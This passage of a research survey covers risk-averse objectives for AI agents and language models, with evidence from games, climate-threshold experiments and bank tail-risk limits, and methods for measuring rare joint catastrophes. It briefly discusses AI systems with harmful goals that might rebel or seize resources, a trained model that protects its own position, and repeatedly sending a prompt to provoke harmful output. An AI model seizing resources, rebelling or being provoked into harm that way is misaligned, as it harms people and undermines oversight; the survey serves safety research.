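*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Twenty scored below 0.09 on its index of risk-taking, so low risk-taking seems to be the norm. In bargaining games where each side names a demand, Anthropic's models asked for 32% to 41% of the total. Two players who each ask for 41% will always agree but leave 18% unclaimed. How much a model cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not predict how much it demanded.

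*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) measures risk attitudes outside games. It separates a model's estimate of how risky a situation is from how the model acts on that estimate. A model may escalate because it estimates that war is unlikely or because it tolerates the risk, and a risk-averse objective would change only the tolerance.

### Training a language model to be cautious

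The most direct attempts to make language models risk-averse have a different purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes risk aversion as a second line of defence in case an AI system turns out to have harmful goals. A system that is risk-averse about resources would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of seizing far more, so people could pay it not to rebel.

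*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses a utility function under which a gamble's value is exactly its entropic risk measure, with τ = 0.01 per dollar. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth $38. A 10% chance of a prize is worth less than $11, however large the prize, so such an agent would be cheap to pay off. A risk-neutral agent would value a 10% chance of $1 billion at $100 million.

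A rival could also extort it easily by creating small risks of large losses. By the same formula, it would pay up to $540 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000, whereas a risk-neutral agent would pay at most $10.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model to be risk-averse on low-stakes gambles and tested it on gambles with astronomically large stakes. The share of safe choices rose from 2% to about 70%, which the researchers consider too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

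Dhoot and colleagues instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to act as if they always had it in front of them. They then tested the models on questions in different formats, for instance with probabilities given in words instead of numbers. On two models, the best character-trained versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on examples of correct answers. On the other two, the versions trained on examples did as well or better. One character-trained model refused gambles it should have accepted. All four also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which could matter in a long negotiation.

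These tests involve chance but no opponent. The character is cautious about "the resources under my control", which makes this an own-tail objective. Where the training worked best, the caution carried over strongly to decisions about computing time but only weakly to those about saving lives or about a user's money. A model trained this way might protect its own position in a crisis while taking risks with everyone else's.

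### The missing experiment

No study seems to have varied a language model's objective in a crisis game. The closest work with several models, by Qu and colleagues, used maths debates, which involve no standoff.

A proper test would start from one model and train versions that differ only in their objective: expected return, CVaR of the model's own result, and CVaR of the total harm to everyone. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) already trains a single model on CVaR so that users can choose the level of caution after training. Its aim is to prevent harmful text, but the method would let researchers vary α in a simulated crisis without training a new model each time.

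The versions would then play a game like Payne's, changed so that nuclear war counts as worse than defeat, a third state suffers if the fighting spreads, and every scenario runs both with and without a deadline. Cautious models should play against each other, against neutral models and against rivals that know they are cautious. Researchers would record how often war broke out, which side backed down and how much the third state lost. They should also check the models' attitude to risk inside the game, because training on gambles may not carry over to it. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as students in four geopolitical simulations, and doing the same here would add a human comparison.

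The test would need many more games than Payne played. If neutral models ended one game in ten in all-out war, it would take about 430 games for each objective, or roughly 13,500 decisions, to show reliably that caution halves that rate. That is feasible, because Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers.

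## Observation: people facing shared disaster and banks under tail-risk limits

No trained agents have yet operated in the real world for years under a tail-risk objective. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people had to pay to prevent a shared loss, and from banks, which have worked under tail-risk limits since the 1990s.

### Groups that lose everything together

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) ran the game that Merhej and colleagues later simulated with learning agents. Each of six players started with €40 and gave €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%.

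An equal share of the target is €2 a round, which leaves each player with €20. The last two columns compare that €20 with a player's expected payoff if nobody gives anything.

| Chance of ruin if the target is missed | Groups that reached the target | Each gives an equal share | Nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

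Risk-neutral players should let the group fail when the chance of disaster is 10%, but failure is harder to justify at 90%, because paying would have left everyone five times better off on average. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version and added groups whose members started with between €20 and €60 each. These groups divided the effort unfairly.

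Agents that maximise CVaR at α = 0.1 should do better than these groups. If nobody gives, the worst tenth of outcomes is ruin in all three rows, so the agents would value giving nothing at zero and prefer the certain €20 even at a 10% risk. They also lack the stag hunter's reason to hold back, because a member who pays while the others fail is no worse off in the tail, where the money is lost either way. By this measure, the people in the experiment were not very cautious, or did not trust each other enough for their caution to matter.

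### Not knowing where the danger starts

Players in that game knew the target exactly, but some groups of ten in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) did not. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and everyone lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, players made nonbinding proposals for the group target and nonbinding pledges of how much they would contribute.

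When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, groups avoided the catastrophe 18 times out of 20. It made no difference whether they knew the size of the loss or only that it lay between €10 and €20. Each failure came from one person who bought far less than they had pledged. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, no group avoided the catastrophe. Groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, and most players broke their pledges.

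The incentives explain the collapse. When the threshold is known, a player whose five expensive chips bring the total to 150 spends €5 to save €15. When the threshold is uncertain, each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment. It is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

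The same reasoning predicts that cooperation is sustainable only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than

15 / (1 - 0.05) = 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 people. When the threshold was known, eight in ten groups were safe. When it lay between 145 and 155, four in ten were certain to be safe. When the range was 140 to 160, just beyond the predicted limit, every group failed.

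A CVaR objective would change that threshold. At α = 0.1, an agent gives a one-percentage-point reduction in a small chance of catastrophe the weight of ten, so the range can be as wide as 158 chips. Ten such agents could each buy 20 chips in the 100-to-200 game, and none would gain by buying fewer. In this case, caution about one's own losses could prevent a joint catastrophe that risk-neutral players fail to avoid.

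This case is fragile, though. If one member withholds ten chips, the chance of catastrophe rises to 10%, and catastrophe fills the worst tenth of outcomes. The other members' expensive chips then make no difference to their CVaR, so they would do better to stop buying them. When α is 0.1, CVaR gives an agent no reason to cut the chance of a disaster from 90% to 50%, or from 50% to 10%, whereas a risk-neutral agent would count both as improvements.

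Better information helps, but perhaps not enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used the ten-round game again. Some groups had a known target of $120, while others knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range had narrowed to between $108 and $132. Among groups with a known target, 90% gave at least $120, compared with 30% of those left with the wide range and 70% of those warned, although the difference between the last two could be chance. Only 20% of the warned groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe, or $22 per player.

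### Does a cautious person behave differently?

Most participants in the 2012 experiment were risk-averse according to a questionnaire, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that risk aversion had no discernible influence on their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han got the same null result in their AI race. Questionnaires measure attitudes to risk imprecisely, so neither result rules out an effect, but any effect is probably smaller than that of knowing where the threshold is.

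The evidence from bargaining fits theory better. In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) ran three experiments and found that risk aversion is a disadvantage unless the agreement might turn out worse than no deal, as the classic models predict. But they add that this effect may be smaller than that of focal points, divisions that stand out to both sides, such as an even split.

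*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* reports that people reached agreement less often when the sum they were dividing was risky. The paper attributes this to competing ideas of fairness, since it is unclear whether the person who bears the risk deserves extra for it. Changing people's attitudes to risk would not settle that disagreement.

The evidence about Chicken is less direct. In laboratory games where each player has one safe and one risky action, people choose the safe action more often than the risk-neutral equilibrium predicts, and risk aversion can explain the gap. This suggests cautious people would yield more in Chicken. But those games are versions of matching pennies, where one player's win is the other's loss, so there is no joint catastrophe to avoid.

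### How a limit can deepen the worst losses

Banks offer a different kind of evidence because their daily rules include tail-risk measures. Since January 1998, regulators have allowed large banks to use their own VaR estimates to set the capital they hold against market losses. Basel III, a later international agreement, replaced VaR with expected shortfall, which is another name for CVaR. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) quotes the regulators' reason for the change, which was that VaR fails to capture tail risk.

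Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, had shown how that failure changes behaviour. In their model, a trader maximises expected utility but must keep the probability of ending below a floor at or under α. For example, a trader with logarithmic utility might start with 100 and face a floor of 90 with α = 5%. Protection against a moderate loss costs 1.25 times its average payout, while protection against a crash costs twice its average payout because money is most valuable when everyone is short of it.

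| Outcome | Probability | Wealth, no limit | Wealth, VaR limit | Wealth, limit on expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 112 | 110 | 107 |
| Moderate loss | 15% | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Crash | 5% | 50 | 49 | 70 |

The VaR limit forces the trader to protect against the moderate loss but permits a 5% chance of ending below the floor, so the trader leaves the crash uninsured. To fund the protection, the trader gives up a little wealth in each of the other two outcomes, which makes the crash loss larger. The last column shows Basak and Shapiro's proposed remedy, which caps the present value of all losses below the floor, here at 2. Because a larger crash loss uses up more of this cap, the trader insures against part of it.

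In Basak and Shapiro's scenarios, the worst losses under a VaR limit are often two to ten times those under their alternative, but only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. At least for one trader, the main harm of a VaR limit is therefore the missed chance to use the alternative, rather than the small increase in the worst losses.

Expected shortfall differs slightly from the remedy they proposed, which counts every loss below a fixed floor. Expected shortfall instead averages over a fixed share of outcomes. A trader can meet an expected-shortfall limit by reducing losses in the milder part of the tail while the very worst outcomes get worse, so this limit can also lead to larger losses than no limit.

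The problem is more serious when the trader doesn't bear extreme losses, as in Shavell's cases of firms that can't pay. Armstrong (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, argues that neither VaR nor expected shortfall constrains such a trader, who can earn a lot for very little measured risk by selling insurance against ever rarer and more feared disasters. Limits based on an ordinary risk-averse utility function do constrain the trader. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) offers another solution, enforcing the VaR or expected-shortfall limit throughout trading instead of once at the start.

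### When every bank sells at once

So far the trader's choices have not moved prices. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010) study what happens when they do. Banks act on the risk they perceive, their actions move the market, and that movement is part of the risk. In equilibrium, the risk banks perceive must equal the risk their own reactions produce, which the paper calls endogenous risk.

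Suppose ten identical banks each hold bonds worth 100, funded by capital of 10 and borrowing of 90. Each uses expected shortfall to estimate its tail loss, which comes to 10% of its holdings. This loss may not exceed the bank's capital, so each bank is exactly at its limit. Bad news then lowers the price of the bonds by 2%. Each bank loses 2, which leaves it with bonds worth 98 and capital of 8. It may now hold only 80, so it sells 18. Suppose also that the price falls by another 1% for every 10 that each bank sells and, for simplicity, that each sale goes through before the price reacts.

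| Round | Price falls by | Capital left | Holdings allowed | Each bank must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 2.0% | 8.0 | 80 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 6.6 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 5.7 | 57 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5.3 | 53 | 4 |
| When sales stop | 6.4% in total | 4.9 | 49 | 0 |

The news justified a fall of 2%, and the banks' limits caused the rest. If only one of the ten banks had to obey such a limit, the rule would work for that bank because the other nine wouldn't be selling. The price would fall by about 2.2% in total, and the bank would keep capital of nearly 7.9.

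Estimates of tail loss usually rise after prices fall, which forces banks to sell more. If the estimate here rose from 10% to 12% after the bad news, each bank would have to sell 31 in the first round instead of 18.

*Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) simulated a whole economy and found that widespread use of VaR led to lower prices, deeper and longer slumps, and more volatility. Basak and Shapiro, however, found that VaR-limited traders raise volatility in falling markets but reduce it in rising ones. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg) found that such traders tend to reduce volatility overall, as regulators intend, although in some cases extreme losses become more likely.

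Defenders of the limits reasonably reply that a bank without one can fail by itself. With capital of 10 and no limit, a bank might borrow enough to hold 300, and a 3.4% fall in price would then bankrupt it. Even a bank that started with holdings of 100 and sold nothing after the bad news would fail if the price dropped by another 8.2%. A bank that kept to its limit could survive a further 10% fall, although its own forced sales might cause part of that fall. Since one bank's failure can also start a wave of selling, abolishing the limits would probably be worse than keeping them. Systemic risk measures try to capture the risk to the whole system, which the limits don't measure.

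### The gilt crisis of 2022

British pension funds have used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds to protect against changes in interest rates. LDI funds borrow to hold more UK government bonds (gilts) than the pension money alone could buy. When the government announced large tax cuts on 23 September 2022, gilt prices fell sharply and lenders demanded more collateral. The LDI funds had to raise cash quickly, so they sold gilts, which pushed prices down further.

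LDI and similar investors sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks, and three firms accounted for 70% of the sector's sales, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*. Pinter (2023), in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, used individual transaction records to trace the sales to the funds' worsening positions in loans and interest-rate contracts. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, estimate that forced sales lowered prices by around 10%, about half of the total fall. In the ten-bank example, forced sales cause about two thirds of the fall.

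The pension schemes behind the funds mostly had the money to rescue them. But that money was in separate accounts, and moving it took time, especially for pooled funds that served many schemes, so the funds sold gilts instead. Within days, the Bank of England began buying gilts as a temporary measure. Bank Underground's *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), by Bank staff, notes that prices might have fallen further without the purchases.

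These funds were responding to demands for collateral rather than to an expected-shortfall limit, so the crisis is evidence about the loop but not about CVaR itself. It still raises doubts about own-tail caution, because the pension funds had bought the strategy to make themselves safer.

An earlier episode involved VaR more directly, but the evidence is weaker. Some banks and hedge funds lost heavily when markets fell in August 1998, and many of them apparently managed risk with VaR. Basak and Shapiro suggest that their model could explain the losses and the high volatility, but they did not test this against the firms' trades.

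### From banks to learning agents

A bank's tail-risk limit covers only that bank's extreme losses, just as the objectives in most of the experiments with trained agents cover only each agent's own. Banks also react to the same prices with similar models. Learning agents could be even more alike, since many may be copies of one program. In the overtaking game, identical drivers block the road far more often than independent ones.

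Basak and Shapiro's result applies less well to agents that maximise CVaR directly. Their trader has a different objective and treats the tail limit as a constraint, so it buys less protection where the limit allows. An agent that maximises CVaR has no such motive to let its worst outcomes get worse. The result does apply to agents that maximise expected return subject to a tail limit, which is a natural design for a developer who wants both profit and safety.

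Banks also have protections that agents in a game usually lack. A bank that breaches its limit can raise capital instead of selling assets, whereas an agent can only change its actions. A central bank can buy assets when everyone else has to sell, but a standoff between two agents has no equivalent unless someone builds one. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Bank of England designed its gilt purchases as a temporary and targeted backstop.

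Faster decisions could ease a crisis or worsen it. Slow human decisions made the gilt crisis worse because the pension schemes' money arrived too late, and software might have moved it in seconds. But the selling took days, which gave the Bank of England time to notice and act. Ten trading agents with the limits in the example could complete every round before anyone at a central bank had noticed the first.

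## Measuring rare joint catastrophes

If a group of agents can fail together faster than anyone can step in, developers have to estimate the danger before deployment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that there is not yet much data on real failures of agent systems, partly because organisations fear for their reputations. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on testing, but most tests are too short to be likely to catch a rare catastrophe.

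### How many runs it takes

If catastrophes happen with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record can't rule out at 95% confidence, which is approximately

3/n

Fifty episodes without a catastrophe rule out only catastrophe rates above about 6%. Slumbers and colleagues counted crashes over 50 episodes, and Payne's crisis study had 21 games, so neither was likely to reveal a disaster that happens once in a thousand encounters. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a catastrophe.

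Measuring the rate takes far more runs than that. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of an estimate from N runs as (1 - p)/(pN), where p is the true rate. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, reducing the standard error to 10% of that rate takes a million runs. If a cautious objective halves the rate, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 470,000 runs for each objective.

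*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) found this problem in a simulated humanoid that learned to stand. After training for just under 300,000 episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it long enough to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall would have taken more episodes than training did. In random tests of 50 versions of the agent, 36 never fell, so the tests couldn't rank those 36 against each other.

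CVaR estimates depend on the same rare outcomes. At α = 0.05, an estimate from 50 runs uses only the worst two or three. Suppose an agent gets a return of 10 in 99% of runs and has a disaster, with a return of -50, in the other 1%. Its true CVaR is -2. About 60% of the time, 50 runs contain no disaster and the estimate is 10. With one disaster the estimate is -14, and with two it is -38, so every possible estimate from 50 runs is off by at least 12.

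Having many possible partners also makes rare catastrophes harder to detect. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, and perhaps only one is dangerous. If that pair crashes in 10% of its encounters, 50 encounters between randomly chosen pairs have a 2.6% chance of revealing it. Testing every pair 29 times would give a 95% chance, but would take 5,510 encounters. Some disasters need three particular agents, and there are 1,140 groups of three.

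Repeated runs also provide less evidence than they seem to. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three AI models each read safety information about nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. They obtained 267 usable answers but estimated the effective sample size at between 9 and 267, because answers about the same chemical are not independent.

Testing a training method also takes many training runs. If five runs all produce safe agents, the method could still produce reckless ones up to 45% of the time (at 95% confidence), however many episodes each set of agents plays. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 runs, all producing safe agents. Gonzales and colleagues used one run in their grid games, and Roman and colleagues used three.

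### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the catastrophe common in the test and then corrects for the change. Each run gets a weight, which is its probability in reality divided by its probability in the test. The estimated rate is

(sum of the weights of runs that end in catastrophe) / (number of runs)

Suppose two drivers each independently overtake 1% of the time, so both overtake and block the road once in 10,000 encounters. A tester makes each overtake half the time instead. In 1,000 test runs, both overtake in about 250. Each of those runs has a weight of (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000, which is 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 5.5% of that rate. Plain simulation would need 3.3 million runs to be as precise.

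This calculation multiplies the two drivers' separate probabilities, so it is wrong if the drivers tend to make the same mistake at the same time. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their choices, the true rate is 11 in 10,000, but a tester who assumes independence still gets 1 in 10,000.

Assuming that language models' errors are independent is a poor default. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Both papers measured errors on questions rather than decisions in a standoff. Assuming independence also doesn't always understate the risk. When Tunctürk and colleagues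 let their three models vote, the vote failed somewhat less often than it would have if the models' errors were independent.

Testing agents one at a time doesn't reveal whether their failures share a cause. Suppose 100 agents each fail 1% of the time. In the worst 1% of cases, between four and five agents fail on average if their failures are independent, but all 100 fail if one flaw causes every failure. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show that when agents run on the same underlying model, part of the CVaR of their combined harm remains however many agents there are. In the paper's analysis, one agent's error can also lead others to err. If each error triggers half an error elsewhere on average, one initial error leads to an average of two in total.

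Safety tests for self-driving cars already use importance sampling. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test in which one surrounding car drives more dangerously than usual while the others drive normally, and weights correct the resulting crash rate. The weights depend on a model of normal traffic. An earlier paper on the test, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that this model produces realistic crash rates. But if other drivers learn that the tested car always gives way, they may cut in more often than the model assumes, and the estimated crash rate will be too low. Crashes that require two surrounding cars to make unusual moves at once also remain rare in the test, because it changes the behaviour of only one.

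*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. They alter a copy of the model until it often produces the rare output, then weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. For one family of simple events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

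The altered copy may learn one route to the event and miss the others. Most estimates are then too low, and a few are far too high, because a run that happens to reach the event by a missed route has an enormous weight. Long interactions make this worse. If the altered model's probabilities differ from the original's by 10% in the same direction at each of 100 steps, the weight changes by a factor of nearly 14,000. Altering two agents in this way raises the factor to about 190 million. Yang and colleagues also keep the model's input fixed, whereas in a negotiation each model's input includes the other's latest reply.

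### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't alter the agents. Instead it concentrates on runs that are already heading for trouble. The tester defines a series of increasingly dangerous levels and starts many runs. Those that reach the first level survive, and the tester discards the rest and copies the survivors to restore the original number. The copies continue separately, with new chance events, and the tester repeats the procedure at each level. The estimated rate is the product of the fractions that got through:

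p = f_1 × f_2 × ... × f_m

Suppose there are six levels, and one in ten of the runs that reach each level passes it. The catastrophe rate is then one in a million. Estimating this rate with 1,000 runs per level takes 6,000 partial runs and, under ideal conditions, gives a standard error of about 23% of the rate. Plain simulation would need more than 18 million complete runs to match that precision.

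*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) used splitting to estimate how often two self-driving cars collide when they move into the same lane from opposite sides. One of the cars can notice the other and turn back. The levels are six nested ellipses around each car, and a collision occurs when the innermost ellipses meet. The two methods roughly agreed where collisions were common enough for plain simulation to measure. In the safest setting, splitting gave a collision rate of about 5 in 10 million, while plain simulation produced no collisions. Extending the range at which the car notices the other by about 10% cut the rate roughly 350-fold, an effect that plain simulation could not measure.

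Both cars follow fixed rules, and distance is a natural measure of danger between them. A crisis is harder to divide into levels because it may go from calm to war in a single move. Learning agents are also harder to copy. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) saves everything the simulator needs to restart a run from each level. For learning agents, that includes their memories and whatever they have learned so far, because a copy without them would behave differently.

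If no run reaches the next level, the estimate is zero, which is easy to mistake for proof of safety. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a way of scoring estimates that can handle zeros and penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. They also apply splitting to the internal activations of small language models. Their splitting method often beat the strongest alternative when both kinds of error counted about equally, but the alternative, which tends to overestimate, did better when underestimates counted for much more. Underestimating the probability of a joint catastrophe is usually the worse mistake, so a method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice.

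### Searching for failures

Testers can also search directly for situations in which agents fail. Uesato and colleagues trained a program to predict which starting positions would cause a failure. Their final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the program on weaker versions saved earlier in training. Using its predictions, they needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall by a simulated humanoid, compared with 110,000 for random testing, and 5 episodes instead of 1,000 to find a crash by a simulated car. They also combined the predictions with importance sampling to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, from 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

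The method relies on strong agents failing in similar ways to weak ones, which is doubtful in Chicken. When Hutter's standard learners played, one always yielded, so training on them would have given a program little evidence that agents with more foresight could both stand firm.

Finding a failure also doesn't show how often it happens. The search in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) produced collisions in 85% of its episodes, although the same kind of simulated driver had none in ordinary runs, so the 85% measures how good the search is rather than how dangerous the traffic is.

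A search that controls another agent may also find disasters that no real opponent would cause. Adaptive stress testing, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reviews, reduces this problem by looking for failures that are likely under normal conditions. But behaviour that was once unlikely may become routine when opponents adapt. For example, a rival that gains whenever the tested agent backs down has a reason to look for that agent's weak points.

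Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for failures that don't require a hostile partner. Agents trained on a shared reward should estimate similar returns from the same situation, so a large gap between their estimates may mean they are about to miscoordinate. The researchers run only the tests that start with such a gap. In one game, 23% of these tests ended in failure, compared with 5% of random tests. In another, the selected tests had a higher average reward than random ones but also more failures, so the average reward hid the failures.

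The threshold for a suspicious gap has to be estimated from trial runs, and 25 runs are too few to reliably select the most suspicious 1% of situations. The share selected varied from 0.4% to 12%. "Failure" here means a reward in roughly the lowest 5% in random testing, which is far milder than a catastrophe.

In Chicken, a test for standoffs would instead have to look for expectations that can't both come true. If both drivers expect 20, they are about to block the road, even though there is no gap between their expectations. The gap is large when one expects 20 and the other expects 0, but there is no danger because one plans to overtake and the other to stay.

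### Extrapolating from milder cases

Extreme-value methods use the pattern among less serious outcomes to estimate how often the worst ones happen. Traffic researchers often use time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed course. Suppose this time falls below two seconds in 1% of encounters and below one second in 0.1%. If the share keeps falling tenfold with each second, the time reaches zero, meaning a crash, in 0.01% of encounters. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) makes this kind of estimate by fitting a standard tail curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to near misses. The curve is essential because, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out, a count of near misses doesn't by itself give the probability of a crash.

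The pattern may not hold when agents react to each other. Drivers who brake harder as they get closer will crash less often than the curve predicts. Two drivers who have both committed to going first may crash without any earlier near misses, so the curve would not predict the crash.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small sets of prompts. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if the model has never done so in testing. They convert p into the score

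-log(-log p)

They then take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high, fit a line, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose that, among 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have a p of at least one in a million and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. Extending the line gives a predicted p of about 1.7% for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million.

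When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes tested, forecasts of the highest risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

They assume future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and they did not test users who adapt. Someone who wants to provoke the model could find the prompt with a 1.7% chance of working and send it 41 times, and it would probably work at least once. Two models talking to each other can also drift into exchanges unlike any in the test set, because each reply becomes part of the other's next prompt.

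### What a test has to report

To show whether cautious agents prevent joint catastrophes, a test has to report at least these results:

- the joint catastrophe rate, with an upper limit if none occurred
- each party's loss in those catastrophes, including losses to outsiders
- separate results for two cautious agents, two neutral agents, and one of each
- the same results after the co-players have adapted

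Reporting only the trained agent's own CVaR can completely hide risk shifting. The table compares an ordinary driver with one who buys a heavier car and one who waits for a clear road. If there is no collision, the ordinary driver and the other party each get 5, the driver with the heavier car gets 4 and the other party 5, and the driver who waits gets 2.5 and the other party 7.5. Both CVaR columns use α = 0.05.

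| Driver | Collisions | Own loss | Other driver's loss | Bystander's loss | Own CVaR | Joint CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 50 | 50 | 20 | -17 | -42 |
| Heavier car | 2% | 5 | 80 | 60 | 0.4 | -52.6 |
| Waits | 0.2% | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The driver with the heavier car and the driver who waits have the same individual CVaR, so reporting only that number would make them look equally safe. But waiting prevents nine in ten collisions, while the heavier car prevents none and makes each one worse for everyone else. The collision rate isn't enough on its own either, because the ordinary driver and the driver with the heavier car collide equally often.

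A simulator can count harm to others only if its designers include that harm in what it measures. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) counts collisions among the surrounding vehicles separately from collisions with the tested car. If the tested car avoided a crash by forcing two others into each other, the results would include that collision.

Cross-play matters because mixed encounters may be the most common kind. If 10 of 20 agents are cautious and the other 10 are risk-neutral, 100 of the 190 possible pairs are mixed. Testing cautious agents only with each other misses all 100.

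To test for adaptation, the tester must measure the catastrophe rate twice, first with fixed co-players and again after those co-players have trained against the cautious agents until their own returns stop rising. In the overtaking game, about 310 encounters per measurement would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise in blockages from 1.3% to 5.3% as neutral drivers adapt to maximin ones. The tester should also let the cautious agents keep learning, since they may respond to the co-players' new behaviour.

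Partners that react to an agent are not always a better test of it than partners that don't. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trained some cars in traffic that reacted to them and others in replayed recordings of real traffic. The cars trained in reactive traffic were better at negotiating with others, but those trained on recordings did better between four and six seconds into a drive, because simulated drivers can become passive over time while recorded ones stay assertive. Training on a mixture of both gave the most reliable results. Co-players in a standoff could become passive in the same way, which would make a cautious agent look safer than it is.
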